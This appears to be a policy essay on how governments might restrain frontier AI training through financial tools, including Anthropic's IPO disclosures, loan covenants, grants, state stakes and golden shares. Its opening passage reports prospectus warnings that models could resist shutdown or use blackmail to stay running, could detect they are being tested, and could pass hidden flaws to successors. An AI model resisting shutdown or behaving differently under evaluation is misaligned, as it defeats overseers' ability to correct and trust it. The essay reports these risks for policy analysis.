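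Anthropic describes a plan, which it calls "closing the loop", for its models to help build their successors. Mowshowitz reads this as the core of Anthropic's business plan and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the effort fails. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company also acknowledges that models could pass flaws to later models that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them.

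Anthropic is fairly frank about misbehaviour by its models. It warns that models could resist shutdown or use blackmail to keep themselves running, and some of its models have already shown "self-preserving" behaviour, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that, in the draft Reuters saw, Anthropic called it a "significant limitation" of its safety tests that a model may detect that it is being tested. The prospectus also covers deliberate misuse, including a September 2025 episode in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into roughly 30 targets, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

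Anthropic says it may be unable to insure itself against the worst outcomes because "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity to cover the damage from a catastrophic incident, according to CBS News. This warning is useful to governments because it comes from the company best placed to seek such insurance and implies that the public would bear much of the loss.

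The prospectus is most precise about control. On its cover, Anthropic states that one special share gives a company owned by the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Another special class of shares lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elect a majority of the board, or four of seven directors according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The founders' share expires only after their company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days in a row and another 450 days have passed, International Business Times reports.

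### What Anthropic left out

Journalists and analysts published dozens of figures from Anthropic's draft prospectus, but none gave a model's FLOP count, the cost of a single training run or the date of the next one. Regulation S-K doesn't require companies to disclose these. The closest the draft came to a schedule was a remark that Anthropic needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive. The Indian Express notes that the draft also gave no figure for spending on safety research. In a separate blog post, Anthropic reported that safety received 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in a sample week in July.

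A government could try to estimate the size of a training run from Anthropic's accounts. Tom's Hardware estimates Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 at $5.9 billion or more. If between a tenth and a quarter of that went to a single final run, the run used between about 10²⁶ and 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP at Denain and Wu's prices. The top of that range is nearly twelve times the bottom, a gap equal to about 18 months of growth in training compute at the trend rate of 5× a year. The estimate therefore can't show whether Anthropic is on the trend or a year behind it.

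The accounts are also published late. Anthropic published its results for the first half of the year almost four months after June ended, and any training run whose costs they included had probably finished by then. Contracts for future computing give better early warning. A government that saw a developer reserve several times its present capacity for 2028 would have time to ask what the capacity was for.

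### Listed, half-visible and private developers

Anthropic's disclosures are unusually easy to interpret because it has only one business. Larger companies report results by segment, based on the divisions their managers use to run the company. They must normally report a segment separately once it reaches 10% of revenue, profit or assets, but they do not have to make AI training a segment.

SpaceX's AI segment, which it gained by merging with xAI, lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and spent $7.7 billion on capital investment in the first quarter of 2026, according to press coverage relayed by Tech Jack Solutions. The segment probably also includes the social network X, which xAI owned before the merger, and the data centres that now serve Anthropic. Alphabet reports the shared cost of developing its general models under corporate activities, along with other central expenses. Meta includes most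 of its AI work in the segment that earns its advertising income.

| Developer | Status in November 2026 | What the accounts show about AI | Who controls the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed | A whole company devoted to AI | Seven co-founders, 50.1% |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, listed | An AI segment with other businesses in it | Elon Musk, 85.1% |
| Google | Part of Alphabet, listed | Costs spread over segments and a corporate line | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, just over half |
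| Meta | Listed | Costs mostly inside the advertising business | Mark Zuckerberg, about 61% |
| OpenAI | Private, with a confidential filing | Nothing it has to publish | A non-profit foundation appoints the board |

Materiality widens the difference. A training run that costs $500 million equals about 11% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, and a reasonable investor would want to know about it. The same run is less than 1% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue and little more than 0.1% of Alphabet's annual revenue. As a developer grows, a run of a given size matters less to its investors, although it is no safer for anyone else. Securities disclosure therefore falls far short of the third condition for a financial lever, that its trigger should track the scale of training.

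OpenAI is the largest gap, and will probably remain so until it lists its shares.

### Whether disclosure restrains a developer

Supporters of using disclosure to influence developers argue that fear of lawsuits keeps developers truthful, that shareholders who learn of the dangers demand more caution, and that reckless developers then find it harder to raise money.

A company is liable to investors for a material misstatement in its registration statement, even an honest one, and its directors and underwriters are liable unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. In a 2023 case against Facebook, a federal appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024, leaving the ruling in place. Anthropic therefore had a strong legal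 reason to admit that its models had already misbehaved, on top of any wish to be candid.

But the same liability encourages companies to warn about everything. Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*). It lists human extinction alongside risks involving the Pentagon and the chief executive's reputation (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A long list protects the company in court but gives readers little help in judging which risks are likely. Investors can also recover only what they lost on the shares, so they have nothing to sue for if a developer hides a danger to the public and its share price doesn't fall.

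Investors read the warnings as risks to the company's value. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* treats a rogue model as an operational problem that could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation or lost customers. Harm to other people affects the share price only through such costs, and shareholders can't lose more than the value of their shares. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that destroys the company should lower its value to shareholders by about $1.5 billion, or 0.1%, whether the disaster costs the rest of the world $2 trillion or $20 trillion. By comparison, Anthropic's shares fell 13% between the opening trade and the close on their first day of trading.

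Even a worried shareholder has few ways to press for caution. Public investors can't outvote the founders at Anthropic, SpaceX, Alphabet or Meta. Shareholders may put proposals to a company's annual meeting, but an investor who bought $25,000 of Anthropic shares at the listing must hold them for a year first, and the vote would normally only advise the board. At Apple, which has no controlling founder, a 2024 shareholder proposal for a report on the company's use of AI lost with 37.5% in favour.

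Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives its shareholders another ground to sue. Its directors have to balance profit against the interests of people the company affects. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue to enforce that duty if together they own 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Many investors could meet that threshold. But a court would accept any informed, disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement might approve, so a suit over a large training run would probably fail.

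The trust has much more power than public shareholders because the directors it elects could vote to slow training, but investors' money gives them no say over the trust. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he sees it as a sensible governing body rather than a guardian of AI safety.

Shareholders can still sell, and a falling share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and pay its staff. So far, growth has moved the price. Traders on prediction markets marked the company down by about 4% when they learned that its revenue had grown by only 45% in a quarter, according to Mowshowitz. He also notes that Anthropic won't slow the frontier on its own, although Amodei called for a slowdown in September. If the most safety-minded of the listed developers tells investors that it will slow down only when its competitors do,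 a government that wants a slowdown will need a rule that covers them all.

Disclosure can also help a developer raise more money, because investors accept a lower return when they are less worried about hidden problems. Anthropic's prospectus replaced rumours about its losses with audited accounts and showed a large cash balance. The extinction warning did not visibly reduce demand for the shares. Nobody can tell how the sale would have gone without the warning, but a listing that raises this much almost certainly adds more to a developer's training budget than the warnings take away.

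### Earlier disclosure laws with social aims

Congress has used securities disclosure to change companies' behaviour before. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 covers listed companies whose products need tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold. They must find out whether the minerals came from the Democratic Republic of Congo or its neighbours, where mines partly funded armed groups, and report on the checks they made. The SEC estimated the initial cost to companies at $3 billion to $4 billion.

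The first reports, in 2014, gave readers little information. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, estimated that 67% of the companies could not determine which country their minerals came from. The law still affected the mines, because some buyers stopped buying from the region. Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018), in *More legislation, more violence?*, estimated that the law increased battles by 44% and looting by 51% in areas with an average number of mines. Parker and Vadheim (2017), in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, also found that looting increased and that fighting shifted towards gold mines, which were harder to regulate.

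Congo's government banned mining in the same provinces for about six months from September 2010, so the ban may have caused some of the early damage. Baik and colleagues later reported that companies sourced more responsibly over time. But in 2024 the GAO said it had found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo.

A less famous part of the same Act worked better. Section 1503 requires mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports, although a government website already published the same records. *The real effects of mandated dissemination of non-financial information through financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these mines with mines whose owners did not report to the SEC. It found that safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, while output per worker fell by about 0.9%.

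Mine owners had to report on their own conduct, which they could change directly, and the citations they reported came from government inspectors. Companies that bought minerals had to report on strangers several steps down a supply chain, and the cheapest response was to leave that supply chain. An AI developer is more like a mine owner, because it controls its own training runs. But AI has no inspectors who count violations in a standard way, so a company could report few incidents by not looking hard for them. Even with a good measure, the mining result suggests that disclosure would improve safety moderately and reduce production by less than 1%. Effects of that size might influence developers' conduct but wouldn't limit the scale of training.

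### SEC policy and proposals for AI

The current SEC wants companies to disclose less. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, has argued that disclosure should cover what is financially material and be lighter for smaller companies, and in January 2026 he invited comments on an overhaul of Regulation S-K. In September 2025, after President Trump called for an end to quarterly reports, Atkins said the SEC would propose letting companies report every six months. Training compute has been growing about 50% a quarter, which more than doubles it in half a year, so a government relying on six-monthly reports would be further behind developments in training.

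The commission has also weakened two ways disclosure could restrain companies. In September 2025 it said it would no longer hold up a listing because a company requires shareholders to take claims to private arbitration instead of court. In November its staff said that for the coming season of shareholder meetings they would mostly stop ruling on whether companies may leave shareholder proposals off the ballot, which makes it easier for companies to exclude them.

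Disclosure rules with social aims have fared badly. The SEC adopted a climate disclosure rule in March 2024, suspended it within weeks when opponents sued, and stopped defending it in court a year later. In 2017, SEC staff said they would not recommend enforcing the most demanding part of the conflict-minerals rule, even though Congress had ordered the SEC to write the rule.

The most direct proposal on AI came from the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee in December 2025. It recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, describe how their boards oversee it and report its material effects on their operations and customers. Atkins was sceptical, arguing that existing rules already cover new technologies. The recommendation was about how companies use AI, so even full adoption would not require developers to report the size of their training runs.

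Chakravorti wants a second prospectus, which would set out the risks that a developer's products pose to the public. This would remove the materiality problem, because developers would have to disclose a danger even if it cost shareholders nothing. But the SEC's powers are largely tied to protecting investors, so Congress would probably have to require the document, as it required disclosures about conflict minerals. The requirement would also need its own trigger, because if it covered only companies that sell shares to the public, OpenAI would be exempt and would have another reason to stay private.

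California has avoided that problem by not relying on securities law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not they are publicly listed. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, and all covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state. This trigger is tied much more closely to training compute than materiality is, but developers still don't have to announce a training run before it starts.

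## Conditions on loans and state capital

Securities disclosure can show a government what a developer plans, but lenders and shareholders can also set terms before providing money. A condition on training could be a clause in a loan contract, a term of a public grant or a right attached to a share. Governments could attach such conditions to their own funding or use regulation to get private lenders to impose them.

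### How supervisors influence bank lending

Bank supervisors mostly influence what a loan costs the bank, and rarely tell a bank whom to lend to. Under the international Basel standards, a bank has to fund part of each loan with its shareholders' money, called capital, and riskier loans need more of it. Suppose a bank holds capital equal to 10% of its risk-weighted loans and lends $1 billion to a data-centre company. The loan needs $100 million of capital at a risk weight of 100%, and $150 million at 150%. If capital costs the bank seven percentage points a year more than other funding, the extra $50 million of capital adds $3.5 million a year to the bank's costs, which it can recover by charging 0.35 percentage points more interest.

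That would hardly affect a purchase of chips. A developer that recovers the cost of its chips over five years, at an 8.5% cost of capital, would need only about 0.9% more income from them each year. If supervisors made the bank fund the whole loan with capital, by the same arithmetic the interest rate would rise by 6.3 percentage points and the developer would need 17% more income. The developer would turn to a non-bank lender well before the rate rose that far.

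Supervisors also limit how much a bank can lend to one borrower. For a national bank in the United States, the normal limit is 15% of its capital, plus another 10% if the borrower pledges collateral that is easy to sell. A bank with $200 billion of capital could lend a single data-centre company up to $30 billion without such collateral. Supervisors may add together loans to several companies that depend on the same source of repayment, as data centres that all rent to one developer might. But the limit applies to each bank separately, so a group of banks can share a loan that is too large for any one of them.

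Guidance is less formal. Supervisors publish their expectations, and examiners raise them when they inspect a bank. Banks usually comply, but American guidance issued in 2013 on risky company loans pushed some of that lending to other lenders.

These tools exist to prevent losses that could make a bank fail. A supervisor can object to a loan because the data centre might stand empty, but not because a model trained there might be dangerous. The two concerns can conflict, because a long lease to a rich developer makes a loan safer for the bank, and the richest developers train the largest models.

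### Who lends to data centres, and what they could demand

Much of the lending bypasses banks. In October 2025, Meta financed its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana through a separate company owned 80% by the investment firm Blue Owl and 20% by Meta. That company sold about $27 billion of bonds, and the fund manager PIMCO bought the largest part. Meta rents the site on a renewable four-year lease and has promised to cover part of the loss in the site's value if it leaves early. Bank supervisors have no say over which bonds a fund buys. Insurers also buy such debt, and their state regulators, like bank supervisors, are concerned with losses.

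Bondholders who wanted to put a condition on training would have to require the site's owner to include it in the lease, which would bind the tenant. For example, the tenant might promise not to start a training run above 10²⁷ operations until an outside evaluator had tested its previous model. The bondholders' trustee would check compliance by collecting signed certificates, as lenders already do for insurance and debt levels. A breach would count as a default, which would let the bondholders demand early repayment or take over the site.

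Lenders would probably waive such a breach, because they depend on the tenant's rent. The tenant could also move the run to one of its data centres that the contract does not cover. Lenders have more leverage before they have paid out all the money. The investors who committed $34.5 billion for Anthropic's chips are paying in about 16 stages, and each payment could depend on a recent safety test.

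### What a new legal purpose would involve

In 2026, international financial institutions warned about losses from AI lending. In January, BIS economists noted that private lenders charged AI firms about the same interest margins as other borrowers, so either the lenders were underestimating the risks or shareholders were overestimating the rewards. The IMF fears a "triple whammy" if AI earns less than investors expect, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Share prices would fall, borrowers would struggle to repay debts, and suppliers would not receive the revenue that customers had promised.

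A financial supervisor that shared this fear might raise capital requirements during the boom, which would slow some data-centre building. In a slump, it would probably lower them to sustain lending. Neither decision would depend on how much computing power is used to train a model.

American securities law offers a precedent for controlling credit according to its purpose. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required the Federal Reserve to restrict borrowing to buy shares. Under Regulation U, a lender that takes listed shares as security may lend at most half their value if the loan is for buying shares. The borrower signs a form stating what the loan is for. The rule covers many non-bank lenders as well as banks. A similar rule for AI could require anyone who finances a large computing project to collect a signed statement of the largest training run planned there. Officials could inspect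 the forms and prosecute false statements.

The other precedent, the Credit Control Act of 1969, was much broader. It let the President authorise the Federal Reserve to control any kind of credit to fight inflation. President Carter used it in March 1980. Borrowing fell sharply while the economy was already shrinking, and the Federal Reserve removed the controls by July. Congress let the Act expire in 1982.

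Either kind of control over AI lending would require a new law. Recent policy has moved away from such controls. An August 2025 executive order told bank regulators to stop encouraging banks to turn away lawful customers for political or reputational reasons.

### The CHIPS Act as a precedent for public grants

A government can set conditions on the money it provides. The best American example is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which funds semiconductor factories. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2024), a notice to investors, describes the terms of a Commerce Department award of up to $7.8 billion, plus $65 million for training workers. Intel was to build or modernise 12 facilities in four states. Commerce would reimburse Intel's spending as each project reached milestones such as finishing a building, producing wafers or finding outside customers.

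Intel also agreed to spend at least $35 billion on research in the United States from 2024 to 2028, and to limit dividends and share buybacks. If a project earned more than a set amount, Intel might have to share the excess with the government, up to 75% of the award for that project. For serious breaches, Commerce could suspend payments, add conditions, end the agreement, or recover some or all of the money (known as clawback).

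The restrictions on China come closest to a limit on scale. For ten years after an award, a recipient may not materially expand its chipmaking capacity in China or other countries of concern. Commerce's 2023 rules limit expansion to 5% of a facility's capacity, or 10% for some older types of chip. A company must notify Commerce of a planned expansion and may have to repay the whole award if it exceeds the limit.

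A grant to an AI developer could use the same structure. The developer would report the size of its largest training run so far and notify the government before exceeding it by a set percentage. The Commerce Department would check the computing records, and the developer would lose the grant if it exceeded the limit without approval. Auditing a training run would be harder than auditing a factory, because a developer can rent computing in several countries and a run leaves no building to inspect.

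Most of Intel's conditions lasted less than a year. In August 2025 the government agreed to take Intel shares in return for the rest of the money. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August lists the conditions Commerce removed, including the milestones, the profit sharing and the workforce requirements that went beyond existing law. The $35 billion research commitment is not among the remaining terms. Intel must still observe the limits on foreign expansion and on joint research with certain foreign entities, and Commerce may recover money if Intel breaks them.

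Congress had written those surviving limits into the Act. An agency could easily drop a training condition it had negotiated on its own authority, so a lasting condition would have to be in the law.

### How much a public loan could buy

The risk that a company might have to repay an award deters it only if losing the money would hurt. Intel's whole award would have covered Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs for about ten weeks at its third-quarter rate. A developer with more than $100 billion in cash could repay a grant of that size and keep training.

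The value of a cheap loan similarly limits how much its conditions can cost the developer. Suppose the government lends a developer $10 billion for ten years at two percentage points below the market rate, with the whole sum due at the end. The developer saves $200 million a year, which is worth about $1.3 billion today at a discount rate of 8%. It would accept conditions that cost less than that, and safety tests would cost much less.

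A loan condition that delays a new model could cost the developer more than the loan is worth. Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter. At the third-quarter rate, those models bring in about $4.5 billion a month. If a one-month delay cost Anthropic a third of that revenue, the loss would exceed the value of the loan.

The loan would also add to the developer's budget. At the mid-range price in Denain and Wu's formula, $10 billion buys about 4.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for 44 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Unless the loan replaced other funding, a government that lent on condition of careful testing would probably get better-tested models and more training.

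### Federal lending and the backstop debate

Federal loans have so far reached AI mainly through its suppliers. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent Constellation, a power company, $1 billion to restart a reactor at the Three Mile Island site. Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's output for 20 years. The department may lend only when it sees a reasonable prospect of repayment, so, like a bank supervisor, it focuses on whether the borrower can repay the loan.

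The government has also combined loans with shareholdings. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports Defense Department loans of $620 million to Vulcan Elements and $80 million to ReElement Technologies, which supply materials for magnets. Japan has pledged $550 billion of investment in the United States under a trade deal. A committee chaired by the Commerce Secretary recommends projects, and the President chooses among them. The pledge could provide a large amount of state-directed money, though Japan can decline to finance a project.

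In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal "backstop", a government promise to cover lenders' losses, could make it cheaper to finance chips. She withdrew the word within hours. Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout.

A loan guarantee would give the government a strong position to set conditions, because lenders could insist that the developer meet them or lose the guarantee. It would also make borrowing cheaper for everyone the government covered, and the public would bear the losses if demand for AI collapsed. The deals that Mint describes are with companies in fields such as chips, minerals and quantum computing, not with frontier developers, so the debate is still about what the government would do in a crisis. A government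 that had ruled out a rescue might change its mind if a developer's failure threatened the developer's lenders, and it could then set conditions that no healthy developer would accept.

In the financial crisis of 2008, the US government offered banks capital in exchange for shares and restrictions on executive pay and dividends. Ten of the largest banks repaid $68 billion in June 2009, partly to escape the pay restrictions, after less than a year under the terms.

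### What the government got in Intel

The US government's stake in Intel is the model for most recent discussion of state stakes in AI companies. Under the terms in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 22 August, the government pays $8.9 billion, almost all of it money that Intel expected to receive as grants, for up to 433 million shares, or just under 10% of the company. The government must vote as Intel's board recommends, except on matters that would harm Intel's relationship with the government or Intel's ability to keep to the deal. Intel announced that the government would have "no Board representation or other governance or information rights".

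The government therefore has less say than an ordinary shareholder with the same stake. But the agreement also gives it a warrant to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, which it can use only if Intel's stake in its contract chipmaking business falls below 51%. This deters Intel from selling the business. Mint puts the current value of the government's holding at about $41 billion. If that counts only the shares, each is worth about $95, and using the warrant would cost Intel's other shareholders about $18 billion.

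A government could tie a warrant to training in the same way, requiring the developer to issue new shares at a token price if it trained a model above a set size without passing a test. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, new shares equal to 5% of the company would cost the existing owners about $70 billion. Unlike clawback, this penalty would grow with the developer's value, and a developer with plenty of cash could not avoid it. An independent auditor would need to certify whether the developer had triggered the warrant, since a passive shareholder sees no internal records.

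The difficulty is persuading a developer to agree. Intel had to give the government the shares and warrant to receive money already awarded to it. According to the Cato Institute's *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick's Federal Takeover Attempt*, Commerce asked in July 2026 for 51% of a small company called Pure Lithium. The company offered 9.9%, then walked away because the proposed funding would have built a factory it did not control. Its lawyers thought the deal would "cripple" its ability to raise money elsewhere. Cato, a think tank that opposes government ownership, adds that the CHIPS Act gives Commerce no express authority to take shares. Intel warned investors that a court or a later government could declare its deal void.

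### Proposals for stakes in AI developers

OpenAI first raised the idea of a public stake in the company. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a CNBC report that White House officials had discussed it with Altman for more than a year. OpenAI would donate shares, and an investment vehicle would pass profits to American households. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had discussed giving the government 5%. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had held no such talks.

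At the $852 billion valuation of OpenAI's March funding round, 5% was worth about $43 billion. Altman wanted other companies to join. In *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, Hill and Menke describe a plan for a fund holding 5% each of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, worth about $800 billion in total. They argue that the fund would be too small to meet the country's financial needs. No published account of the plan includes conditions on training, and a company that designs its own gift is unlikely to include a demanding one.

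Officials in Washington have mostly discussed who should receive the gains. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* cites a report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants to put the shares into savings accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick prefers a sovereign fund. According to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, TIME asked President Trump in the autumn whether the government might take stakes in the two companies, and he answered "I might".

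Mint's *Maybe I should do it* reports that in November he told the New York Post it was "probably not too late" for a stake in Nvidia, but he had not raised the idea with the company. By the end of that month he had announced no stake in Nvidia or in a frontier developer.

### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would impose a one-off tax, paid in new shares, that gives the government 50% of each class of an AI company's stock. Sanders also wants the public to have a say in the industry's decisions. The American people "must have the ability to slow it down", he said in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his office's June 2026 announcement.

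The tax would cover companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI, including developers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The Treasury would adjust that compute threshold each year as training methods improve. The covered companies also include operators of AI data centres, makers of the chips inside them and companies that build advanced robots, so the compute threshold applies only to model developers.

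The President would appoint a commission of seven from lists supplied by congressional leaders. The commission would vote the shares and place representatives on each company's board. The representatives would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even against the company's financial interests, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so. They could see internal plans and monitor compliance with a training limit from inside the company.

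If the commission's representatives filled half of a board, they could block a new computing contract that needed the board's approval, but without a majority they could not order managers to stop a run that the board had already approved. The bill also forbids the commission to use its votes in competing companies to coordinate their "competitive conduct", and a common limit on the size of training runs would probably break that rule. The commission could still restrain one developer at a time, but that would give the others an advantage.

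The bill's financial terms could restrict training more than its voting rules. Whenever a company later issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to issue as many again to the fund for nothing. Suppose a company worth V raises M by selling shares, so that it is then worth V + M. The existing private owners hold V/2 before the sale. Afterwards the fund holds half and the new investors hold M, which leaves the existing owners with

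(V + M)/2 − M = V/2 − M/2

They lose 50 cents for every dollar the company raises, unless the investment adds more value than it costs. Anthropic's $117.6 billion share sale would have cost them about $59 billion. A developer would try to borrow instead, or raise less.

The bill would also separate AI businesses from other businesses within 90 days. No company with other lines of business could own an AI company, and an AI company could not own or finance other businesses. Google and Meta could then no longer fund their models with advertising income, and the models' new owners would have to borrow or sell shares, with new shares subject to the tax. Of all the proposals for public stakes, this clause would do the most to make funding a binding constraint on the largest companies.

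The bill has little chance of becoming law. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Sanders follows Trump toward government stakes in private firms* that senators of both parties had already reacted badly to the idea, and John Fetterman, a Democrat, said it sounded "communist". Democrats won control of Congress in November, but if the bill has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to introduce it again.

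### Golden shares

A golden share gives its holder a veto over particular decisions, whatever the share is worth. British governments used them in the 1980s to protect privatised companies from foreign takeover, and the government still holds one in Rolls-Royce. The US government obtained one when it allowed Nippon Steel to buy US Steel in 2025. The US government can veto cuts to promised investment, moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, sending production or jobs abroad, and closing certain plants. Trump controls these rights while he is president, after which they pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments.

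In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. Lutnick reportedly told the company that the President would use his veto under the share. US Steel reversed the decision, and the government neither went to court nor cast a formal veto.

A golden share in a developer could require government consent before any training run above, say, 10²⁷ operations. Officials would need access to the developer's computing records to check that it had asked for consent when required. If it went ahead without consent, the government could ask a court to stop the run. The court could not undo a finished run, so officials would have to detect a breach within the weeks or months that training takes.

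Nippon gave the government a golden share because it needed approval for the takeover. Developers also need things from the government, such as export licences, public contracts and permits for power plants. Cato, citing Bloomberg, says the administration has already obtained a stake in Trilogy Metals in return for approving a road to the company's Alaskan mine. A developer might accept a government veto over training in return for a licence, contract or permit, although a court could ask whether the agency had authority to make that trade.

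### What a small state investor can ask for

A sovereign fund that buys a few per cent of a developer has the most influence before it pays. In a private funding round it can negotiate a separate contract, which might entitle it to safety reports, restrict how the developer uses the money or let the fund sell its shares back after a breach. The developer will agree only if it can't get similar money from someone who asks for less. Without such a contract, a fund that has already paid can criticise the company in public, sell its shares or, if they carry votes, vote.

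Some of these requests would create legal burdens for a foreign fund in the United States. Detailed safety test results, for example, could count as the kind of technical information that gives CFIUS jurisdiction over an investment. The Gulf funds that own parts of American developers therefore have a reason to ask for very little.

Norway's sovereign fund, one of the most active state shareholders, tries to influence how companies manage AI through ordinary shares, holding no more than 10% of any listed company. In 2023 it published its expectations on responsible AI, asking boards to understand and manage the risks. In 2024 it supported an unsuccessful proposal for Apple to report on its use of AI. The fund normally can't buy unlisted companies, so it could not have joined the private funding rounds in which developers negotiate terms.

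No sovereign fund appears to have publicly made its investment in a frontier developer conditional on safety tests or a limit on training. State investors have set other conditions, such as investing locally, which local governments in China have often required of companies they fund. Beijing told them in January 2025 to move away from this practice.

### Influence and the interest in growth

A state that owns part of a developer gains when the developer grows, and limiting training could lower the value of its shares. Intel's case gives some grounds for concern. When the Commerce Department became a shareholder, it removed most of Intel's obligations, and its stake was later worth several times what it cost. Trump and Lutnick reportedly pressed Apple to have Intel make some of its chips while Apple was seeking tariff relief, and Trump later took credit for bringing the companies together.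 The administration wanted a strong domestic chipmaker anyway, so these facts don't prove that it helped Intel because it owned shares.

In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares the government to a referee with a stake in the teams. Trump told CNBC in November that he would have "loved" to take a stake in Nvidia but worried about accusations of insider trading. The government decides where Nvidia may export its chips, so it would know of changes that move the share price before other investors. It already has a financial interest in those decisions, because a January 2026 rule gives it part of the proceeds from certain chip sales to China. Trump also personally owns Nvidia shares worth tens of millions of dollars, which the White House says outside institutions manage.

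However, the state already benefits from growth through taxes. The federal government takes 21 cents of each dollar of taxable company profit. A 5% stake would add a claan on 5% of the remaining 79 cents, bringing the total to about 25 cents, while a 50% stake would bring it to about 60 cents. A small stake therefore adds less to the conflict than its critics suggest, though it makes the gain more visible to politicians.

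Sanders's fund would extend the conflict to households. It could spend 5% of its value each year, about $350 billion by his estimate, which he says would pay every American roughly $1,000. If the commission blocked a training run and the fund lost a tenth of its value, the payment would fall by about $100. The bill lets the fund pay out without selling shares, and Sanders expects the money to come from dividends. Many AI companies make no profit, so voters who wanted the payments would have a reason to want faster growth.

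| State capital | What the state could do about a breach | Its gain from the developer's growth, apart from taxes |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | Stop payments or demand the money back | Safer repayment, but no extra interest |
| Grant | Recover the award | None, unless the terms share profits |
| Small passive stake | Sell the shares | A small part of the rise in value |
| Half the shares | Block some decisions through the board | Half the rise in value |
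| Golden share | Veto the run or ask a court to stop it | None |

A golden share gives the government the most influence over a single training run and the least financial interest in allowing it. A loan gives it less influence, and the government loses money if restrictions drive the developer into default. But once the developer can comfortably repay, the government gains nothing more as a lender if the developer trains a larger model.

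A government can have other reasons to favour growth, such as competition with China, whichever instrument it chooses. The American golden share also gives the veto to the President personally, so its use depends on one person's view of the industry. DeHaven expects the Democratic Congress to investigate the government's stakes in 2027. Democrats have complained that no safeguards stop those stakes from influencing permits and regulation. Similar safeguards would matter if the government took shares in a developer whose models it also had to test.

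## How easily other money replaces what is withheld

A developer can look for another lender if it dislikes one lender's conditions, or for a domestic investor if it loses a foreign one. The effect of a financial control therefore depends on how much of the missing money the developer finds elsewhere.

Suppose that a lever reaches a share s of the money a developer would have spent on training, and that other sources replace a fraction r of it. The real cut is

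s(1 − r)

If money sets the size of the run, the cut delays the developer by d years, where g is the yearly growth in training compute:

d = −ln(1 − s(1 − r)) / ln(g)

A hypothetical developer gets 30% of its training money from investors whom a government then shuts out. Training compute grows 5× a year.

| Fraction replaced (r) | Real cut in training money | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6% | 14 days |
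| 50% | 15% | 37 days |
| None | 30% | 81 days |
| −50% | 45% | 136 days |

In the last row, each dollar the government keeps out drives away another 50 cents from investors who were free to stay. This can happen if they treat the loss of one backer as a warning.

The estimated delays are based on the assumption that replacement money costs no more than the original and arrives in time. A developer with enough cash to cover a year's spending has a year to find replacement money.

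### Where the replacement can come from

Existing rules leave most sources of replacement money open. The table compares an American developer that loses a foreign investor because of CFIUS with a Chinese developer that loses American investors because of the current outbound rules (Part 850).

| Replacement source | American developer | Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic investors | Open | Open |
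| Its own revenue | Open | Open |
| Listed shares | Open, even to passive foreigners | Open, even to Americans without special rights |
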